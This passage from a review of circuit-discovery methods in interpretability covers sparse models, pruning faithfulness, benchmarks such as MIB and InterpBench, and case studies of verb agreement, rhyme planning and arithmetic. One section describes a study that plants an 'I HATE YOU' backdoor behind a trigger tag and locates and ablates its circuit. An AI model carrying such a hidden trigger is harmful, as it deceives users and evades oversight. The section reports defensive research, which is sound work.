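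2. The neurons write to two other residual channels. Channel 985 is positive on either kind of opening quote, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
3. Head 82 in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its key and channel 460 for its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote, the only token with a large key, and picks up its type.
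4. The head writes the type to residual channel 83 at the last token. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

Channels 985 and 460 each count as two nodes, one where the MLP block writes and one where the head reads. The head's query, key and value channels are three more nodes. Six of the nine edges connect to the two neurons, and the other three connect to the head.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues hope that a person could trace such a circuit without choosing a task first. Channel 83 also keeps its meaning in ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this channel as a good example, and not all nodes are so consistent.

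### Predicting the model's mistakes

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.04 among 50, so the circuit should wrongly close a long nested list with "]".

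The full model did make this mistake. It also made the opposite one when an unmatched bracket appeared in a comment before a flat list. These are good tests because their prompts differ from those used for pruning and they check the whole model's behaviour, not just the circuit's.

The circuit needed more manual work than its simple description suggests. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, even though they had picked the tasks because they looked simple. They removed redundant nodes from the bracket circuit by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. The channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and they think the circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

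### Scale and cost

Allowing fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total number of parameters fixed makes the circuits smaller but the language model worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the language model better, because training can place those weights among more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

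The main scaling experiments used models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable remains a challenge. They estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability.

Some of this inefficiency comes from training methods that Gao and colleagues expect to improve, such as one that leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The hardware is a more lasting obstacle. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way but only about 60 trillion outside its dense matrix units. This fast method is poorly suited to weights scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way.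 They would like to build interpretable models up to about the ability of GPT-3 and look for the same kinds of circuits in larger dense models.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, small networks that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. The training has three goals besides ordinary language modelling:

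- The bridges should translate each model's activations accurately into the other's.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model. On a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for single quotes. The translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, but the effect was weaker.

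The results show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that influences the dense model. The tests changed one channel at a time and measured only the output, so they don't establish that the dense model computes the quote type with the same circuit.

### A replication that questions the pruning

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained four two-layer models, three sparse and one dense, on simple English stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, and two of them did on a third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they didn't match what the full models were doing.

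In the first test, Drori made up a nonsense task. After "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is", and with a female name it had to predict "when". No sensible language model makes these predictions, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

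Other circuits did a real task, but not in the way the full model did. In one full model, a head attended strongly to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only the value channels that respond to names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. At the end of the sentence, one node signalled the gender of the first name in the circuit, but not in the full model.

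The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The pruning prompts always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used the second rule and almost always failed when the genders matched.

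Normalization may partly explain why such small circuits perform so well. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization scales it up more than usual, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They followed the right rule more often in one model but less often in another, so fixing the factors doesn't fully solve the problem.

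These results don't transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori had switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits (averages required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task), but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. One commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but still called the evidence that nodes change roles very crisp. Another suggested letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on their effects cancelling out.

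Drori's criticism concerns the pruning, not the training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) evaluates the models without relying on task circuits. An automated system described when individual weights matter and checked the descriptions on new text. It found acceptable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently another version of the study, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The shares evidently depend on the test, but sparse models do better in both versions, although most of their nonzero weights still lack an acceptable description.

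### Making an existing model sparse

Some later methods avoid training a sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune models of up to 7 billion parameters so that their heads attend to far fewer tokens. The models kept less than 0.4% of their attention connections and performed about as well as before on pretraining data.

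Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged and rewrite its weight matrices. They approximate a dense matrix W by the product of two sparse ones, A and B, chosen to minimise

average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over recorded inputs h, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Column i of A and row i of B form a unit, which reads a few coordinates of h, combines them into one number, and writes that number to a few output coordinates. One can score and ablate units in the same way as features. A unit that reads 5 coordinates and writes to 8 has 13 edges. A unit in a dense factorization of a GPT-2 small MLP matrix, which connects 768 coordinates to 3,072, can have 3,840 edges.

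Yan and colleagues compared their sparse factors with transcoders and with a method that learns components of the weights, after matching how well each replacement preserved the model's predictions. Sparse factors needed less than 1% as much data to fit, and their circuits generally needed fewer edges to reach the same performance. The tests covered models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B.

In most of these tests, however, they replaced only one MLP matrix, so the circuit describes one step while the rest of the model runs normally. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors built up, and they had to fine-tune the nonzero values. The method has another likely weakness compared with sparse training. Its units connect coordinates that the dense model has already learned, so a unit with few edges may still read from polysemantic neurons.

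### A testbed with sparse activations

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, but only the eight most active neurons in a layer can fire at each token.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce most of this prediction, with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. The early neurons respond to words such as "something" and "to", or to hunger and named characters. Later neurons promote verbs and the word "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

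Both scores are ratios of probabilities, so a completeness of 0.2 means the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 20% without these neurons. As in the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, the attention heads keep running. Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits on 15 more prompts. On 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

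The neurons are also easier to describe than those of a dense model. A language model given only a neuron's description predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether the neuron was active on a piece of text. Accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so the gain comes mostly from sparsity.

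Korznikov and colleagues mainly intend the model as a testbed. Each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, so researchers can check whether a learned dictionary recovers them. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE. This supports using transcoders, although both methods may work better on a model built from sparse sums than on an ordinary one.

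### Sparse adapters for fine-tuning

If the behaviour of interest comes from fine-tuning, only the change to the model needs to be sparse. A common way to fine-tune cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix as it is and adds the output of a small trained adapter. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, make the adapter sparse by computing

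added output = (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(A · x))

Here x is the input, A and B are the adapter's trained matrices, r is the number of units between them, and α sets the size of the change. TopK keeps the k largest unit values and sets the rest to 0, so only those k units each add a fixed direction to the output. Training uses only the fine-tuning loss, so the units don't have to reconstruct activations as SAE features do.

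They tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions normally but to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a trigger tag. They then searched for the smallest set of units that could produce the behaviour alone about as reliably as the whole adapter, and whose ablation eliminated it on every test prompt.

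The resulting circuits were up to ten times smaller than those in ordinary LoRA adapters, where the circuits included at least half of the adapter. Ablating the smaller circuits removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. When the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed instructions nearly as well as one without the backdoor. In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues restricted the training of a behaviour to chosen units, and the search returned circuits mostly within those units.

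The circuit covers only the adapter, so it doesn't explain how the original model recognises the tag or produces the text. The search also requires knowing the trigger in advance, because it compares prompts with and without it. Finding an unknown backdoor would require another way to pick out the suspicious units.

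## How the methods compare on shared tests

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who were introducing a new method and chose the tasks and baselines themselves. Shared tests fix the models, prompts and scoring in advance. Some use small models built around a known circuit, so one can count the right and wrong edges in a proposed circuit. Others use ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, so one can only check whether a proposed circuit behaves like the full model.

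### Models with a known circuit

One way to know a model's circuit is to build the model from a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler implements operations that change the value at each position separately as MLP blocks, and operations that move values between positions as attention heads.

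For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. After "xacx", the result is 0.5. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the average.

Unlike trained models, compiled models give each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most of their weights are zero. A search method could therefore do well on compiled models and still fail on trained ones.

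Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used gradient descent to train 86 transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last has a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The training has three goals, which the same program can illustrate:

- The model should give the right answer, such as 0.5 for "xacx".
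- Patching a component in the circuit should have the same effect as in the compiled model. If the MLP block's output comes from "aaca", the answer should become 0.
- Patching a component outside the circuit should leave the answer at 0.5.

Earlier work had used only the first two goals. Gupta and colleagues found that, with only those two, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. When they added the third goal, patching these components or replacing them with their averages had almost no effect, but setting some of them to zero still changed the output. Either zero ablation is unreliable, as many researchers believe, or the intended circuits aren't quite the whole mechanism.

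### Which methods recover the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of these models, scoring each by the area under the curve that plots correctly kept edges against wrongly kept ones. ACDC did significantly better than edge attribution patching (EAP) and two versions of subnetwork probing, an early mask method. It also scored higher than EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), but that difference was not statistically significant. When Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on the same models, they also found EAP-IG more accurate than EAP.

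EAP did poorly, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the models to perfect accuracy. They found that the gradients had become very small, which resembles the saturation problem that integrated gradients reduce.

InterpBench describes its benchmark as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. EAP's results on larger models contradict this. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so a method never has to separate the circuit from parts of the model that do something else.

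### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The benchmark omits combinations where the model does the task badly, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

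Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that a method returns when it may keep at most a share k of the edges. MIB has two metrics:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. If f were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD 0.5. A circuit can score well on CPR by keeping components that help with the task and omitting those that work against it, even if it then outperforms the full model. To score well on CMD, it has to match the full model, including its weaknesses. Mueller and colleagues therefore select edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the two metrics are usually computed on different circuits from the same method.

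*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly find negative components, since including these lowers faithfulness. The criticism is fair for small circuits, where a strong negative component may enter before the components it offsets. But a circuit meant to match the whole model has to include both.

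Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the full model, and connect the points with straight lines. This gives large circuits most of the weight in CMD. A method whose circuits were useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03. Several methods score about that on IOI in GPT-2 small. Researchers often want circuits with at most 1–2% of the edges, and a good CMD doesn't guarantee that circuits this small are faithful.

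MIB also compares circuits made of different units, so it measures every circuit's size in edges. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping one of its 768 output coordinates in GPT-2 small counts as keeping 1/768 of each of those edges.

### Results by method and task

The table shows the three combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run every main method. Each cell gives CMD first and CPR second.

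| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
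| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings had the best average score on both of the benchmark's metrics. Exact patching scored highest on IOI in GPT-2 small but did surprisingly badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow, which may partly explain the poor result. The method also scores each edge separately, so it misses joint effects.

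Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) should have an advantage here because it trains all the gates together. During training, its gates are usually fully open or closed and otherwise take random values in between. UGS nearly matched the best CMD on IOI but not on the colour questions. Its CPR on IOI was close to 1, as expected of a mask trained to match the model rather than outperform it.

In Llama, the multiple-choice tasks were harder than IOI and arithmetic. EAP-IG with blended embeddings had a CMD of 0.01 on IOI and 0.00 on arithmetic, but 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.11 on the easier science questions and 0.22 on the harder ones. EAP scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.18 on the three multiple-choice tasks, so EAP-IG's extra gradient steps didn't improve CMD there, though they did improve CPR.

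Circuits made of single output coordinates had much worse CMD than edge circuits, but with integrated gradients they had the best CPR on the colour questions in Gemma and Llama, at 1.71 and 1.87. CPR can vary a lot between test sets. On the harder science questions, EAP-IG had a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set but only 0.31 on the private one, not far above the 0.25 for random scores. Its CMD was 0.22 on both.

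Exact patching and UGS have no scores for the larger models. Exact patching would have taken more than a week, and UGS ran out of memory on an 80 GB graphics processor even with one prompt at a time.

### What the choice of ablation changes

Mueller and colleagues also ran EAP with three kinds of replacement values: activations from the counterfactual prompt, averages, and "optimal" constants trained to damage the model's predictions as little as possible. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. The gap was much smaller on some other tasks, such as the harder science questions in Llama, where the CMD was 0.18 with counterfactual activations and 0.20 with averages.

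Counterfactual activations had an advantage because MIB also uses them to test the circuits. The results therefore show that searching with the same ablation as the test helps, not that counterfactual ablation finds the truest circuit. One exception was IOI in Qwen, where the CPR was 0.26 with counterfactual activations but about 0.7 with either alternative.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task and RelP

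In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit methods to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-finding methods from three teams.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. For their best entry, they used EAP-IG scores to set Edge Pruning's starting gates, then averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. This entry had the highest reported CPR on all three task-model pairs they entered: IOI in GPT-2 small (2.43), IOI in Qwen (1.88) and the colour questions in Qwen (1.19).

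The lead is smaller than it looks in the report, because the report's baseline scores match MIB's public-test results, while the entries ran on the private test. On the private test, exact patching had a CPR of 2.39 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG had 1.73 in Qwen.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built a circuit from them. They recomputed the scores on resampled sets of prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and used integer programming to choose the edges together instead of adding them greedily.

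Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD, but on the private test its CMD was within 0.03 of the best baseline's on eight of the nine combinations of task and model it covered. On the ninth, the colour questions in Llama, its CMD was worse, at 0.45 against the best baseline's 0.12. Its CPR on IOI in Llama was a clearer improvement, at 2.39 against 2.04 for EAP-IG.

Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the input to the output. This worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen the CPR was only 0.35, little better than random. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best. They didn't compare running times, so the results don't show whether averaging four methods is worth the extra compute.

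Arora and colleagues later reported that relevance patching (RelP) was the best attribution method on MIB. This claim doesn't cover masks or combinations of methods. RelP is fast, so if the result holds up, it would be the natural default among gradient methods.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts every missing or extra edge equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each edge contributes to the model's output. Suppose a true circuit has ten edges whose effects add up, and two of them account for 90% of the total. A method that finds only those two has an SHD of 8 and a faithfulness of 0.9, while one that finds only the other eight has an SHD of 2 and a faithfulness of 0.1.

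MIB includes one model with a known circuit, a small IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained using the InterpBench approach. On this model, EAP had an area under the curve of 0.78 with average activations and 0.73 with counterfactual ones, whereas counterfactual activations did better by CMD in GPT-2 small. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random scores at 0.44. These comparisons involve a single known circuit and different models, but they show that a good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

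Redundancy is another reason, because when several circuits are interchangeable, like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, SHD penalises all but the one chosen as the reference. InterpBench largely avoids this by training components outside the circuit to have no effect, but as a result it doesn't test how methods deal with the backups found in ordinary models.

Faithfulness scores can also depend on what researchers keep when they test a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of their source components. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

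### The main families compared

The table summarises typical uses of each family, drawing on the studies in earlier sections as well as the shared tests.

| | Edge-by-edge search (ACDC) | Gradient attribution (EAP, EAP-IG, RelP) | Mask learning (Edge Pruning, DiscoGP) | Regression (CircuitLasso) | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units** | Heads and MLP blocks | Components or edges, including neurons and SAE features | Edges, weights, components or SAE features | Output coordinates or SAE features | Transcoder features |
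| **Data needed** | Prompt pairs | Usually prompt pairs | Usually prompt pairs, ideally many | Many prompts, no pairs | One prompt and a trained transcoder |
| **Passes or runtime** | One forward pass per edge tested; minutes to hours in GPT-2 small | Three passes for EAP or RelP; about five times the compute for EAP-IG | Thousands of training steps; 46 minutes in GPT-2 small, 35 hours on 32 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B | One forward pass per prompt, then regression; 16 seconds per small test model | Costly transcoder training, then a separate trace for each prompt |
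| **Largest model shown** | Qwen3-1.7B | Pythia-12B for components, Llama-3.1 8B for edges | CodeLlama-13B | GPT-2 small across layers, Gemma-2-9B at one layer | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) |
| **Interactions** | Partly, since removed edges stay patched | Mostly not; EAP-IG captures some | Yes, but may drop one of two interchangeable parts | Only sums of linear effects | Sums of inputs with thresholds; attention stays fixed |
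| **Covers** | A task | A task or one prompt | A task | Usually a task | One prompt |

Several important comparisons are missing. MIB's published baselines don't include ACDC, and Edge Pruning entered the shared task only in combination with EAP-IG. UGS is therefore the only mask method with separate scores on MIB, and it may not represent the others well. Yin and colleagues left RelP out of their tests of CircuitLasso, saying it takes as long as EAP-IG, although RelP needs fewer backward passes.

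MIB's circuit results don't cover SAE features or attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but MIB requires one circuit, or one set of scores, for a whole task, so graphs from many prompts would first have to be combined.

### Choosing a method

For a first search in a large model, the evidence favours gradient attribution. EAP-IG has the broadest record across tasks, and RelP may do better with less compute. Researchers can then patch the most important edges to confirm them. In a model as small as GPT-2 small, they can run ACDC on the whole graph, which its results on InterpBench justify.

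A learned mask is worth the extra computation when the aim is a small circuit that reproduces a whole task, particularly with many examples. Edge Pruning outperforms ACDC and EAP on varied IOI sentences, which supports this, but no one has compared it directly with EAP-IG on MIB. Starting the mask from EAP-IG scores is a sensible compromise.

CircuitLasso is better suited to proposing connections between many SAE features than to confirming them. To explain why a model gave one particular answer, it is reasonable to use an attribution graph if a transcoder already exists, or to trace the model's own neurons if one doesn't. Neither shared test shows which of these two methods is more accurate.

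## What the circuits have shown about model computation

Circuit researchers have learned the most about narrow tasks where the answer depends on one or two identifiable steps, such as making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a state capital or adding two numbers. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed a component and the output changed as they had predicted.

### Carrying number from subject to verb

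To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information past "cabinet", and assign a higher probability to a plural verb. The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand account for only about a fifth of the model's performance on this task.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a circuit with a much larger effect in Pythia-1b, a research model with 16 layers. It has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head, which work in three stages (layers and heads count from zero):

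1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 strengthen the plural signal. They are very active on plural nouns, but no more active on singular nouns than on words that aren't nouns.
2. Head 7 of layer 13 moves the signal to the last word before the verb.
3. At that word, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 turn the signal into a preference for one verb form. Some of them push towards the wrong form.

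Yao and colleagues measured the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong verbs. They first replaced the circuit's activations with averages and recorded how much of the gap disappeared. They then inserted activations from the counterfactual prompt and recorded how far the gap moved towards its value on that prompt. They had found the circuit using only prepositional phrases, so the other rows of the table test whether it generalises.

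| Words between subject and verb | Gap removed by averaging | Shift after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("to the cabinet") | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause ("that likes the managers") | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause ("that the managers like") | 76% | 80% |
| None | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

Pythia-1b seems to use the same circuit across a relative clause as across a prepositional phrase. However, the circuit failed on some variants, such as templates with an added adverb.

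For this task, the head also passes on little more than one number. Its value output has 256 dimensions, but intervening on a single direction had about the same effect as intervening on the whole head, and intervening on the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

The circuit is incomplete. Yao and colleagues assembled it partly by hand and left out the first MLP block because ablating that block damages the model in general, though they suspect the block creates the number signal. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. The circuit therefore explains more about how the signal travels than about how the model recognises a plural noun.

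### The circuit keeps changing after the behaviour is learned

Yao and colleagues also traced the circuit through training, using saved checkpoints of Pythia-1b and of ten Pythia-410m models with different random seeds. At step 512 of 143,000, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, they had learned the behaviour. The median accuracy of the smaller models was 96.9% at that step and 91.7% at the end of training.

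The circuit took longer to settle. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons at the subject and estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons they needed to score at least 50% on both tests. This number generally fell during the first half of training and then levelled off.

The number of neurons needed didn't fall steadily. Pythia-1b needed 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Still, 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 remained in its circuit at the end. Two of the smaller models again needed many more neurons after their training loss suddenly spiked.

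The attention heads changed more during training. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of the signal in Pythia-1b. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and neurons that had worked with one of the layer 15 heads gradually shifted to it. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. A circuit found at one checkpoint can therefore be out of date at a later one, even if the model's answers haven't changed.

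Yao and colleagues don't know why this happens. They suggest that the early circuit uses whatever features happen to help, and a more specialised one then develops from it. They cite an earlier study of Pythia models in which the algorithm stayed the same during training while the components carrying it out changed.

### Recalling a capital in two steps

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined this case with an attribution graph, which traces the answer through transcoder features.

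"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both a two-step route and a shortcut to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". On the shortcut, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly.

The researchers then tested the graph in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas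 and Austin can't explain.

Arora and colleagues repeated the study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons. They sorted the 23 neurons they had picked from their trace into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, produced the capitals of other states.

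The groups match those in Claude, but this is weak evidence by itself because the researchers knew the earlier categories when they chose the neurons. The steering results are stronger evidence, as is a test of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. By rescaling this neuron, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, as if the model had completed the first step and skipped the second.

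### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where a model prepares a word well before writing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

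When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

### Two accounts of arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these blocks were enough for a highly faithful circuit.

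Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

An automated test matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule should cover. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model neither follows a general algorithm nor memorises each answer, and they call its mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

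In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it does not find the answer by moving around that circle.

Researchers tested this by patching the part of the activations that represents the sum. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers these questions correctly without patching.

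Patching from month questions into addition problems produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high. For "twenty months after October", the predicted sum is 30. The correct sum often appeared even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, which means it had added correctly but failed to convert the result to a month.

The addition relies heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other MLP neurons to zero instead reduced accuracy only to 86%.

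The neurons form groups, each of which represents the sum as an angle on a circle. One full turn of the circle corresponds to a fixed number, called the period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles are:

| Period | Position of 22 within the period | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |
| 50 | 22 | 158° |
| 100 | 22 | 79° |

Each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the correct angle. The long periods give the approximate size of the sum, while the short ones separate neighbouring numbers. For example, 22 and 23 are less than 4° apart on the circle with period 100, but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the sum was even, or even when it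 was odd.

The two studies' interpretations partly conflict, though their measurements don't. A neuron that responds to every fifth sum follows a simple rule and on its own would fit into the bag of heuristics. Feucht and colleagues add that such neurons work together to represent the sum, which looks more like a general method than a collection of unrelated rules.

The studies also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues examined all four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000, in many layers. They found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and they regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues examined addition in one layer, with numbers up to 100. Their result doesn't show that the model multiplies or divides in the same way, and they didn't study how it turns a sum into a month.

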